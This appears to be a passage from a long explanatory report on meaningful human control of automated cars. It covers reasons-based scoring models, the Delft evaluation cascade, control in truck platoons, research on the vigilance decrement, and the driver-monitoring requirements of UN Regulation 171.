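Engineers who want a car to weigh such reasons have to express them as numbers. Calvert and Mecacci made an early attempt in 2020 with the simulated car that learns to overtake a cyclist. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes that work as combining a taxonomy of tracking and tracing with the proximity scale. The 2020 model represented tracking as a sum over individual reasons, so a gain on one reason could make up for a loss on another, which the two rules never allow.

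In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) took a different approach, using a supervisory layer that monitors each person's reasons separately. They gave each of three people a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the car fully satisfies that person's reason. They based the variables on research into how cyclists and drivers behave.

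| Person | Reason | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Compliance with traffic rules | Crossing the centre line, by distance |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | A car closer than 8 metres, and more than 5 seconds of being followed that closely |
| Driver | Getting there quickly | More than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

Once a limit is passed, the score falls exponentially. For a driver who has spent t seconds close behind the cyclist, where t is more than 10, the formula is:

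driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (t − 10))

After 10 seconds the score is still 1. It falls to 0.82 after 11 seconds and 0.67 after 12. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the supervisory layer triggers a search for another path, and the planning software may then penalize the forbidden lane less. By the formula, this happens after about 11.8 seconds, but in the simulation it happened at 11.5. The car then overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. Without the layer, it stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach the goal.

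Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the layer detects a conflict but does not resolve it. No car could pass this cyclist and keep every score above 0.7, because distance alone lowers the cyclist's score below that level once the car is within about 6.2 metres, and anyone overtaking on a narrow road comes closer than that. Somebody still has to decide whose score may drop and for how long.

In *Assessing the Alignment*, Suryana and colleagues addressed that decision by comparing scores for four paths: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. For each path, they averaged each person's score over the whole path, multiplied the average by that person's weight and added up the results. They then multiplied the total by a balance factor, which is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when someone has none.

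Suppose that staying behind scores 1.0 for the policymaker, 0.4 for the driver and 0.5 for the cyclist, while overtaking scores 0.85, 0.95 and 0.6. With equal weights, overtaking wins by 0.80 to 0.63. If the policymaker has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, staying behind wins by 0.89 to 0.84 before the balance factor is applied. The balance factor lowers both scores because the weighting is lopsided, but it is the same for every path, so it cannot change the winner.

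In the simulation with equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, an odd result for a method meant to include the cyclist. This seems to follow from the formulas, which give a car 1 metre from the cyclist 0.25 for safety and a car 3 metres away 0.37, a small difference for what may be a large difference in danger. Averaging over the whole trip then reduces the effect of the few seconds spent passing. The penalty for crossing the line is also small, since a car 1 metre over it still scores 0.82 with the policymaker. Suryana and colleagues concede that a police officer might regard compliance as all or nothing.

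They also found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winning path, and they do not say which weights are right. But the scores make the choice of weights visible, so a licensing authority could ask a manufacturer which weights its car uses and object to them without reading the source code. *CARE-Drive* (2026) applies the cyclist problem to vision-language models, AI systems that work with both images and text. It provides a way to test whether adding human reasons to such a model's instructions changes its decision to overtake.

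### Which reasons deserve to count

Each of these methods assumes that the designer knows what the people involved want. In 2021, Struik reported a preliminary finding that drivers do not always behave as they intend, which makes their wishes harder to infer. For example, someone may mean to keep a safe distance and still drive too close. The proximity scale suggests that the car should then follow the driver's plan rather than the pedal input, but a car can measure pressure on a pedal far more easily than it can detect a plan. The software registered the Florida driver's touches on the wheel as supervision. Researchers can also ask drivers whether a car acts on their reasons, as *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) did in a driving simulator.

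Intention and behaviour can agree even when the reason is bad, as when a driver wants to speed for fun. If tracking means doing what the driver wants, a car that refuses to speed tracks less well. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can reply that the car is tracking the legislature's reasons instead. But that reply depends on the legislature's reasons being good, which the scale does not test.

Veluwenkamp traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which on a common view is a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that researchers on meaningful human control have tied tracking to the wrong kind of reason by describing it in terms of intentions and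 plans.

Veluwenkamp's argument draws on the theory of responsibility that underlies tracking. Drug addicts with irresistible desires act on their motivating reasons all the time, but they lack control because they cannot act on their good reasons to stop. He concludes that if responsiveness to good reasons gives a person control, a machine must respond to good reasons too. The proximity scale still applies after this change, because both near and distant reasons can be good or bad.

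The Florida crash shows the difference. The lorry across the road was a strong reason to brake, but nothing suggests that the driver wanted to, so a car that responded only to his immediate intentions would not have slowed down. Veluwenkamp's distinction is also an objection to the driver's score in the cyclist model, which measures impatience. Ten seconds behind a bicycle may annoy a driver without giving the car a good reason to cross the line, whereas a passenger who urgently needs a hospital would provide one even if the driver were patient.

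Defenders of the original view can appeal to the position, held by a few philosophers, that normative reasons depend on what people want. Veluwenkamp replies that the more plausible versions of this position refer to what people would want under ideal conditions, so a car should still not follow their actual wishes. A more practical answer is that designers have no direct access to good reasons and must rely on somebody's judgement of them, such as the law or expert opinion. Designers must still do so if they accept Veluwenkamp's distinction, but it gives a cyclist or a court grounds to say that the designers judged wrongly.

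The distinction creates a further problem for using tracking to find out who is responsible. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that good reasons are the same for everyone. On these theories, the driver, the designer and the road authority all have the same reason to avoid a collision, so the car's response to that reason does not show which of them is in control.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that good reasons are shared in this way, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and look for another foundation for their theory. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility, which Veluwenkamp considers the most plausible option. Tracking would then establish only whether a car responds to good reasons and to the facts around it, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible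 for what the car does.

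## Whether anyone is able to answer for the car

*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) lists several people who might have the understanding and sense of responsibility that tracing requires: the driver, a passenger, a designer of the driving system and an employee in a back-up control centre. A vehicle authority needs a way to check whether any of them meets this condition, and researchers at Delft devised a scoring table to do this.

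### The evaluation cascade

In their framework of 2019, Calvert and colleagues introduced the evaluation cascade, which turns a judgement about tracing into a score from 0 to 5. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the method, an assessor lists everyone who might control the car and rates each of them on four aspects:

- A, operational control: how far they steer, brake and accelerate the car.
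- B, human involvement: how far a person takes part in the car's operation.
- C, understanding: how well the person understands the system and can use it.
- D, moral awareness: how well the person understands their moral responsibility for the system.

The assessor then works down the list. On each aspect only the highest human rating counts, on the reasoning that one person who performs perfectly may already be enough to guarantee control. However, the score at each step cannot rise above the score at the step before:

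score at this step = min(best rating on this aspect, score at the previous step)

Here "min" means the lower of the two numbers. After four steps, the rule comes to:

final score = min(best A, best B, best C, best D)

The final score is the lowest of the four best ratings, so the order of the aspects does not affect it. The order only shows at which step the score fell.

Calvert and colleagues tried the method on a dual-mode vehicle. It scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 each for understanding and moral awareness, giving a final score of 2 out of 5. Establishing who or what was operating the car was fairly easy. The scores were low because the people involved understood too little about how the system works, what it does in practice, and their own moral responsibility for it.

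Santoni de Sio and colleagues attribute the ratings of 5 and 4 to the car's control system, although their rule counts only people's ratings. Nobody steers or brakes while such a car drives itself, so counting only people's ratings could put the first aspect near 0 and keep the final score there, however much the designers knew. That would contradict the theory, which allows people to control a car they do not operate. The first aspect makes better sense as a check that someone or something is operating the car.

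The cap also makes the final score ambiguous. A score of 2 at the last step could mean that nobody rated higher than 2 on moral awareness, or that somebody rated 5 and the cap lowered the score. These cases need different remedies, so an authority would want to see the individual ratings as well as the final score.

### When one person has the knowledge and another takes the blame

The Delft study of three crashes helps explain why partly automated cars do badly on tracing. For each crash, Calvert and colleagues looked for a person who met both parts of the condition. They thought a driver should be able to see that failing to step in might cause an accident and bring blame, but they doubted that the drivers could properly judge what the car would do or how quickly they could react.

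Calvert and colleagues inferred that the designers, by contrast, knew the limits of the car, because the manufacturers had stated publicly that their cars could not cope with every situation and needed a watchful driver. But they also inferred from the companies' disclaimers that the designers hardly saw themselves as morally responsible for accidents. They concluded that nobody satisfied the tracing condition.

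The inference from the disclaimers is open to doubt. A company that writes a disclaimer presumably expects somebody to blame it, and the original condition only requires a person to understand, or be in a position to understand, that such blame may be legitimate. Some designers may therefore meet the condition. Calvert and colleagues seem to want designers to accept responsibility as well as foresee it. This stricter reading suits the purpose of tracing, which is to give someone a motive to prevent harm, because a designer who expects the driver to take the blame has less reason to fix the design. An assessor has to know which reading to use when rating designers.

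Suppose an assessor gives an engineer 5 for understanding and 1 for moral awareness, and gives the driver 1 and 5. The first two aspects keep their published scores of 5 and 4. The cascade uses the engineer's 5 for understanding and the driver's 5 for moral awareness, but caps both at 4. The car scores 4 out of 5, although nobody involved meets both requirements. The crash study found much the same split between drivers and designers and counted it as a failure.

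The fault lies in taking the best rating aspect by aspect. An assessor could instead score each person first, by taking the lower of that person's two ratings, and then pick the person with the highest result:

person-first score = min(best A, best B, highest value of min(C, D) for any one person)

The engineer, the driver and the car now each get 1. This rule can never give a higher score than the cascade, because a person's lower rating cannot exceed the best rating on either aspect. It also fits the theory better, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues require at least one agent to have both enough technical expertise and enough moral awareness.

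Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow a group to satisfy tracing, so a defender of the cascade could reply that the engineer and the driver satisfy it together. But the two philosophers' own example of failure is a manufacturer who has the knowledge and a driver who has the accountability. For the engineer and driver to count as one informed group, the engineer would have to tell the driver what the car cannot do, and the company would have to answer for what happens to the driver. Those changes would raise both people's low ratings, and therefore the person-first score.

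Even the person-first rule may ask too little. In their 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that designing for tracing means ensuring that the people along the chain are technically and psychologically capable of their tasks and aware of their responsibility. This suggests a stricter rule, in which the car scores no higher than the weakest person whose task is essential to safety. The three rules give different verdicts on the same people:

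| Ratings for understanding and moral awareness | Cascade | Person first | Weakest essential person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 5 and 1, driver 1 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer 5 and 5, driver 1 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Engineer 5 and 5, driver 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The middle row matters most for Level 2 cars. If an engineer is conscientious and expert, someone can be held responsible, but no engineer could have braked in place of the driver in Florida. If the design relies on the driver to catch the car's errors, the driver's rating has to count. At Level 4 the person in the car has no such task, so an assessor could leave them out.

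In their work on zebra crossings, Mecacci and colleagues also judge people individually. They require designers to make sure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the ability, knowledge or awareness to be controllers. Taken literally, this would stop the car from responding to the reasons of a small child on the crossing, who has none of the three, yet the car must still stop. The best explanation is that it stops for the road authority's reasons, which include the child's safety, so the authority is the controller and the child is the person it protects. Mecacci and colleagues ask how suitable pedestrians in general are for a major role in control, but say that the theory is not meant to answer this.

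### Who assigns the scores

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and expect that policymakers and engineers will usually assign them. Some of those engineers will work for the company that sells the car, and that company has an interest in rating its customers' understanding generously. Drivers are poor judges too, because someone who overestimates what the car can do is likely to overestimate their own understanding of it.

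The rating for understanding also combines theoretical knowledge with practical skill. A driver may know that the car cannot recognise a crossing lorry and still be unable to watch the road for an hour. An assessor might give this driver a 5 after a written test but a 1 after observing them supervise the car. The second rating is more relevant for a supervising driver, because knowing the car's limitation does not help a driver who fails to see the lorry.

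The cascade has an advantage over a points total because a high rating on one aspect can never make up for a low one on another. But comparing the ratings assumes that a 3 for understanding is as good as a 3 for moral awareness. Two assessors could be expected to reach the same result only if they agreed on what each number means.

Some of the ratings could come from tests. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, considered a robot that leaves morally sensitive decisions to a human operator and makes the others itself. The operator might decide, for example, whether to protect the firefighters when that means a victim cannot be rescued. In a focus group, the researchers asked five experts how to measure the operator's control. The discussion suggested that it would be useful to quantify traceability,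 and that performance and situation awareness (a person's understanding of what is happening around them) could serve as objective measures of parts of traceability.

Verhagen and colleagues also suggest classifying what the operator does when the robot makes a decision itself instead of passing it to the operator. If the decision was morally sensitive, stepping in is a hit and failing to step in is a miss. If it was not, stepping in is a false alarm. An examiner could assess drivers the same way by staging errors of the automated system in a simulator. A driver who caught 8 of 20 errors would have a hit rate of 40 per cent, regardless of what they had said about their own understanding.

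Moral awareness is harder to test, because a driver can catch every error without thinking about responsibility. Verhagen and colleagues would add interviews about the reasons behind the results, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines drivers' reports with measures of their behaviour. Interviews with engineers would face a further obstacle, because an engineer who admits to feeling responsible for a crash may create evidence against their employer.

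### Who controls a following lorry

More parties could be in control of a truck platoon than of a single car. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens when a driver joins one. The driver sends a request, and the lead driver accepts it. Automation then takes over the joining truck's steering and speed and closes the gap to the truck ahead to 0.3 seconds, which is less than 7 metres at 80 kilometres per hour. The short gap saves fuel by reducing air resistance. The following driver may now let go of the wheel and pedals but must monitor the system, even though the truck in front blocks almost the entire view of the road.

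Control of the following lorry is now split. The automated system moves it, the lead driver decides where it goes, and the following driver supervises and still handles joining and leaving the platoon. Supervising achieves very little in an emergency, because 0.3 seconds leaves no time to react. Calvert and colleagues therefore argue that the following driver should not be responsible for the lorry's physical movement while it is in the platoon.

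An invented platoon trip from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam tests the idea. The lead driver dislikes the signposted exit and secretly plans to take the next one. When the platoon passes the correct exit, a few of the following drivers notice, grab the wheel and leave the motorway. The others stay in line and end up stuck in a provincial town. The head of the company fires everyone who arrives late, saying "I'm not paying you to sleep." He reasons that each driver sat behind a working steering wheel and only had to turn it.

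Calvert and colleagues reach a different verdict, in which the lead driver satisfied both tracking and tracing. The platoon followed his plan as well as his immediate intentions. He also understood the one function that mattered here, that his lorry set the route for the rest, and knew that others would hold him responsible for the choice. The drivers behind him lacked meaningful control, because their lorries would respond to a turn of the wheel but not to their plan to reach Rotterdam. This includes those who took the exit in time, whom Calvert and colleagues consider lucky because their lorries would have carried them past it if they had been distracted for a moment.

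The following drivers' main problem in this scenario is with tracking. Tracing fails when control is transferred. If it is unclear whether the driver, the leader or the automation is in charge, the following driver may misunderstand the state of the system, which psychologists call mode confusion. Even a conscientious driver cannot then recognise their own responsibility. Calvert and colleagues want each transfer to be clear to everyone involved and the following drivers to receive information about the platoon, especially before they have to drive again.

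The lead driver is also less able to answer for the platoon than the story suggests. Knowing that the other lorries will follow is enough to be responsible for a detour, but a lead driver who has to brake hard needs to know whether every system behind is working and whether the other drivers are ready. Calvert and colleagues recommend giving the lead driver both kinds of information. Without it, the lead driver could meet the tracing condition for the route but not for a collision on the same trip, so a single score for the whole platoon would be misleading. The engineers who chose the 0.3-second gap and the company that sent the lorries out in a platoon are better candidates to answer for a collision caused by that gap, since both could have known that no following driver would be able to react.

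The study also proposes that a lorry follow the leader only while the leader's reasons are compatible with its own driver's. In the story, each lorry would then have taken the correct exit by itself. That would repair tracking for the followers, but their drivers would still need to understand when their lorry might leave the platoon.

Calvert and colleagues assume that the lead driver, as a trained professional, understands the system well enough. The 2024 chapter by Calvert, Johnsen and George gives reasons for caution. Two Boeing Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after sensor faults affected a new automatic control system. The pilots did not know the system was on board and did not manage to intervene. Operators of systems that automatically hold a ship in position described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded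 at once, which made it hard to get an overview. The chapter attributes accidents with these systems partly to poor training and poor understanding of how the whole system works, and treats this as a failure of tracing.

### What is missing in the cars now on the road

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop where eleven invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government discussed the obstacles to meaningful human control in practice. The experts broadly agreed on the problems but did not rank them. Calvert and Zgonnikov note that the findings are not necessarily their own opinions.

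Many of the gaps the experts found in tracing concern the driver. Many drivers of Level 2 cars trust the system too much, and some do not know which mode the car is in. The experts considered it unrealistic and potentially dangerous to expect a Level 3 driver to step in when needed. Driving tests still focus on handling an ordinary car, and drivers may lose even that skill as automation does more of the driving.

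The experts also said that manufacturers, under pressure from competitors and customers, often overstate what their systems can do, and that they explain the limits poorly. Manufacturers seem to know too little about traffic and driver training as well. This weakens the assumption behind the engineer's score of 5 for understanding. Tracing requires an understanding of the effects the system may have in the world, and an engineer may know the software thoroughly without knowing how an ordinary buyer will use it in ordinary traffic.

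Many of the experts thought current systems have too few back-ups for when a driver fails to respond. They also warned that naming a liable party without fixing the cause of an accident can let it happen again. Existing policies are often vague, regulators interpret them differently, and the experts found no clear legal guidance on how to assess meaningful human control.

The workshop had eleven participants, too few to show how common these problems are. Their agreement that meaningful human control is essential is not surprising, since the day began with a presentation on its importance. Calvert and Zgonnikov concede that one can see the problems without using the concept, but they defend it by arguing that no other approach covers the technology, human abilities and society's values to the same extent.

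Calvert and Zgonnikov mainly ask regulators to stop certifying drivers and vehicles independently. An authority could inspect a conventional car and examine its driver separately because the car has no behaviour of its own, but an automated car's safety depends on how its behaviour combines with that of the person inside. Calvert and Zgonnikov want clear criteria for what users must be able to do, and tests of how the car interacts with people inside and outside it. They also want cars that remain safe when something goes wrong, including when the human fails.

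The experts added that approval should continue after the sale. Because manufacturers can change a car's behaviour remotely, they proposed certifying software updates as they arrive and reassessing drivers over time. An update can make a driver's understanding out of date. For example, if a car no longer always slows for a certain kind of junction, a driver who has learned to expect this may drop from a 4 to a 2 for understanding overnight.

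Under such a scheme, more responsibility would trace to the approval authority. In the crash study, Calvert and colleagues had already suggested that responsibility might also trace to approval authorities, because they help decide which systems reach the road. Officials who had tested a car with ordinary drivers would know what the car and driver could do together. If they approved the car after watching those drivers miss its errors, they would share responsibility for the crashes that followed.

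## How well people supervise a car that drives itself

Ordinary drivers who supervise a partly automated car are doing a job that psychologists have studied since the Second World War. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to care, but the longer they watched their screens, the more submarines they missed.

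*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the surroundings and detect rare but critical events. Its example is a driver on a straight, quiet highway who only occasionally has to adjust the speed or brake when the cars ahead do. Partial automation takes over even those tasks and leaves the driver to watch for the car's errors.

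### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth reproduced the radar operators' work with an equally dull task. In *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, Arrabito, Abel and Lam describe a black pointer that moved round a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped twice the normal distance, and the participant had to report it. Each half hour of the two-hour watch contained 12 of these double jumps, about one in every 150 movements, spaced 45 seconds to 10 minutes apart.

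In one experiment on keeping watch, detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that many later experiments confirmed this "vigilance decrement". At least half of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, so it can happen within a single commute.

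Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Warning participants of a "danger zone" in which they should expect more signals had no effect. Other participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the message made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply once the message arrived.

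Shalev describes the message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, treat the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Because the call interrupted and encouraged people at the same time, we can't tell from it whether the interruption or the encouragement mattered. If the interruption was what helped, a chime in the car may help a driver more than a page in the manual about staying alert.

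The loss is sometimes small. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies and found that detection of stationary signals, such as a spot of light, declined quickly but only slightly. Detection of moving signals declined more, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. The data were poor, because most participants had little practice and few experimenters had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, performance barely declined over several hours, though people still missed signals. A road is more varied than a clock face, so Mackworth's 10 per cent cannot be used to estimate what happens in a car.

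In another respect, the clock was easier than supervising a car. It gave 24 signals an hour, while a driver may supervise a good system for many hours before it makes a dangerous error. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer.

### Three ways to miss an error

Researchers disagree about what changes in a person during a long watch. Since the 1960s, many have used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people can tell a signal from ordinary events and how much evidence they require before they respond.

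Suppose a driver has a continuous impression of how wrong the car's behaviour looks. The impression varies by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It averages 0 when the car is driving properly and 2 when it is making an error. The driver's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d′ = (2 − 0) / 1 = 2

A driver who steps in whenever the impression exceeds 1 catches 84 per cent of errors, but also steps in on 16 per cent of the occasions when nothing is wrong. After an uneventful hour, the same driver may wait until the impression exceeds 2. Needless interventions then drop to about 2 per cent, but the driver catches only half the errors. The driver catches fewer errors because the threshold has risen, while sensitivity is still 2.

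Such a shift can be reasonable. People learn during a watch how rare the signals are, and a driver who has braked for nothing several times has reason to wait for better evidence. One 1963 study found a stricter threshold and no loss of sensitivity, but another that year found that sensitivity declined. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one recent study found all three changes, but two later studies using the same method found only the stricter threshold and the lapses of attention reliable.

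These causes need different remedies in a car. A clearer display might help a driver who cannot tell normal late braking from a failure to brake, and an alarm might get a driver who is looking at a phone to watch the road again. Neither is much help to a driver who sees a lorry ahead and assumes, from long experience, that the car has detected it too.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

Drivers are in this position because of how engineers divide the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in chemical plants and other process industries. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

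One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now perform like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. They also need to know what state the process is in, which takes time to learn. Some operators of manually controlled plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

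The other task is monitoring. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens, and called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". The losses Teichner found are too small to support wording that strong. But a plant or a car may need a supervisor who almost never misses a fault, and a person can fall short of that while still being useful.

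Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. For example, a car might correct for a slowly deflating tyre so smoothly that the driver notices only when the car can no longer hold its lane. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, the opposite of a silent failure, in which the car makes an error without warning the driver.

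Her most quoted irony applies less well to cars. The irony is that if a computer controls a plant because it decides better and faster than people do, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the person monitoring it has "an impossible task". A driver can see that a lorry is across the road without checking calculations, but still has to judge whether the car is about to brake. For the first second or two, a car that will brake late looks exactly like one that will not brake at all, and the longer the driver waits to find out, the less room there is to stop.

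*A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) presents twelve researchers' views on automated cars. One of them, Neville Stanton, objected to the assumption that the driver will be the last line of defence. He proposed reversing the roles through "background automation", in which the person drives and the system steps in if they brake too hard or drift out of the lane. Emergency braking already works this way. Software can monitor for a rare event for years without its performance declining, and the driver stays in practice.

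### What drivers do with the system on

Studies of partial automation on the road reach similar conclusions to the laboratory work. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) summarises several of them for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group. Dunn and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers experienced with these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. In the same year, Reagan and colleagues found that drivers became more disengaged the longer they had used a system. They were significantly more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone than when driving manually.

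How well drivers supervise the car changes as they use it, which matters most for anyone testing cars. A driver may supervise a new car well at first, so an examiner who observes only the first week would overrate the driver and car together.

Both results describe what drivers were doing, not whether they crashed. Mütze links drivers' behavior to crashes through a 2006 study of everyday driving, in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study predates cars like the Tesla in Florida, and its drivers were steering for themselves. A car that keeps its lane and distance makes a long glance less dangerous when it works properly, but more dangerous when it errs, because then neither the car nor the driver is dealing with the hazard. Which effect is larger depends on how often the car errs. Mütze writes that it is still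 unclear whether systems that continuously steer and control speed make driving any safer.

The raw figures could also overstate how much the system increases distraction. If people mostly switch it on where driving is easy, they might have been more distracted there even without it.

A simulator removes that difficulty because everyone drives the same road. In the Delft experiment *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 people each made eight automated drives of about 103 seconds along a rural road, overtaking slower traffic at 50 kilometres per hour. On every drive the system failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and steered towards a collision that the driver had to prevent. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

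Failures therefore came about 35 times an hour, more often than Mackworth's double jumps, and the main trials took only about 14 minutes in all. This design suits an experiment on how people correct a car that resists them, but it cannot show how quickly somebody would notice the first error after three months without one. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community, and the researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method rather than as findings about drivers in general.

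### When a better car has a worse supervisor

Drivers who supervise badly do not necessarily make a car more dangerous, because the number of uncaught failures also depends on how often the car fails:

uncaught failures per hour = failures per hour × share of failures the driver misses

Three invented cars show what can happen.

| Car | Failures in 1,000 hours | Share missed | Caught by the driver | Uncaught |
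|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fails once in 100 hours | 10 | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| B, fails once in 1,000 hours | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, fails once in 200 hours | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Car A has one uncaught failure per 1,000 hours. Car B's driver misses five times as large a share of failures, but B fails a tenth as often, so it has only one uncaught failure per 2,000 hours. B is safer than A even though its driver supervises it less well. Car C fails half as often as A, but if that reliability makes its driver as inattentive as B's, C has two and a half times as many uncaught failures as A.

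An improvement in the car is safe as long as the share of failures the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the car's reliability. If the driver misses 10 per cent of car A's failures, doubling its reliability means the driver can miss up to 20 per cent without making the car less safe. If the car becomes ten times as reliable, the driver can miss all of them. The dangerous stage is in between, when the car is reliable enough to make the driver less attentive but still needs the driver to catch its failures.

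For someone who uses the system for an hour a day, car A fails about every three months and car B less than once in two and a half years. Many owners of car B would sell it without ever seeing it fail. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval requirements for partly automated cars, acknowledges in its introduction that the better the system, the more the driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it.

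The calculation leaves out how severe the failures are, and it compares the cars only with each other, not with an ordinary driver. But it shows why safety and control need separate assessments. Car B is safer even though its driver has less control over whether it crashes, because almost all of its safety comes from the engineers. Its driver stops only about half of the failures, while the driver of car A stops nine out of ten.

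### What driver monitoring measures

Manufacturers try to keep the missed share down by having the car monitor the driver. Sensors in the steering wheel detect hands or the force they apply, and a camera follows the driver's eyes and head. The older European rules required only the check on hands. Mütze points out that a driver could let go for a minute before the system switched itself off, during which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels two kilometres, and that a weight on the wheel could defeat the check in some cars.

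Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The system may not start unless the driver is belted in and the monitoring works. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. ETSC had proposed this rule so that drivers absorbed in a touchscreen would also get a warning. The regulation does not apply in the United States.

The warnings then escalate. These are the latest times permitted at speeds above 10 kilometres per hour, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. A manufacturer may act sooner or skip stages.

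| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Order to steer, or to steer and control speed, unaided | 13 seconds | Not specified |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers 600 metres in 18 seconds. If the driver's disengagement leads to more than one such stop, the system must stay off until the car is next started. Under these rules, the Florida driver, who silenced Autopilot's alerts by touching the wheel, could still have answered a hands-on request that way, but he would have had to look at the road to answer a request to do so.

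Before the draft came to a vote, Mütze objected to its five-second limit on looking away. The European Union's rules for distraction warnings allow 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, with an extra 1.5 only in exceptional situations, and the crash research suggests a limit of two seconds. The adopted text kept the five-second limit. It also counts a driver as attentive again after looking back for long enough, which can be as little as 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away, but the regulation lets them choose which one.

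Since then, regulators have moved towards giving the driver less to do. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed standards that let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes documents on vehicle regulation, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that these extensions would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. A proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, would let cars travel at up to 130 kilometres per hour on motorway-like roads without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

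Hands-free driving makes the camera more important, and it also prevents drivers from feeling the steering wheel move. Stanton advised carmakers against a wheel that stays still while the car steers itself. He drew this lesson from the Air France aircraft that crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Its controls gave no feedback, and neither pilot realised that the other was making inputs.

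### Eyes on the road and mind elsewhere

Regulation 171 defines disengagement as the driver's current inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to step in, as determined by the system. The system measures the position of the driver's hands and the direction of their gaze. UNECE concedes that monitoring cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Gaze is only a proxy for attention, though a better one than force on the steering wheel.

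A camera can detect only part of one of the three ways to miss an error. It can detect a driver who looks away and perhaps one who is falling asleep, but a driver who is daydreaming, or who has seen the hazard and is waiting for the car to react, may still face straight ahead. Bainbridge noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

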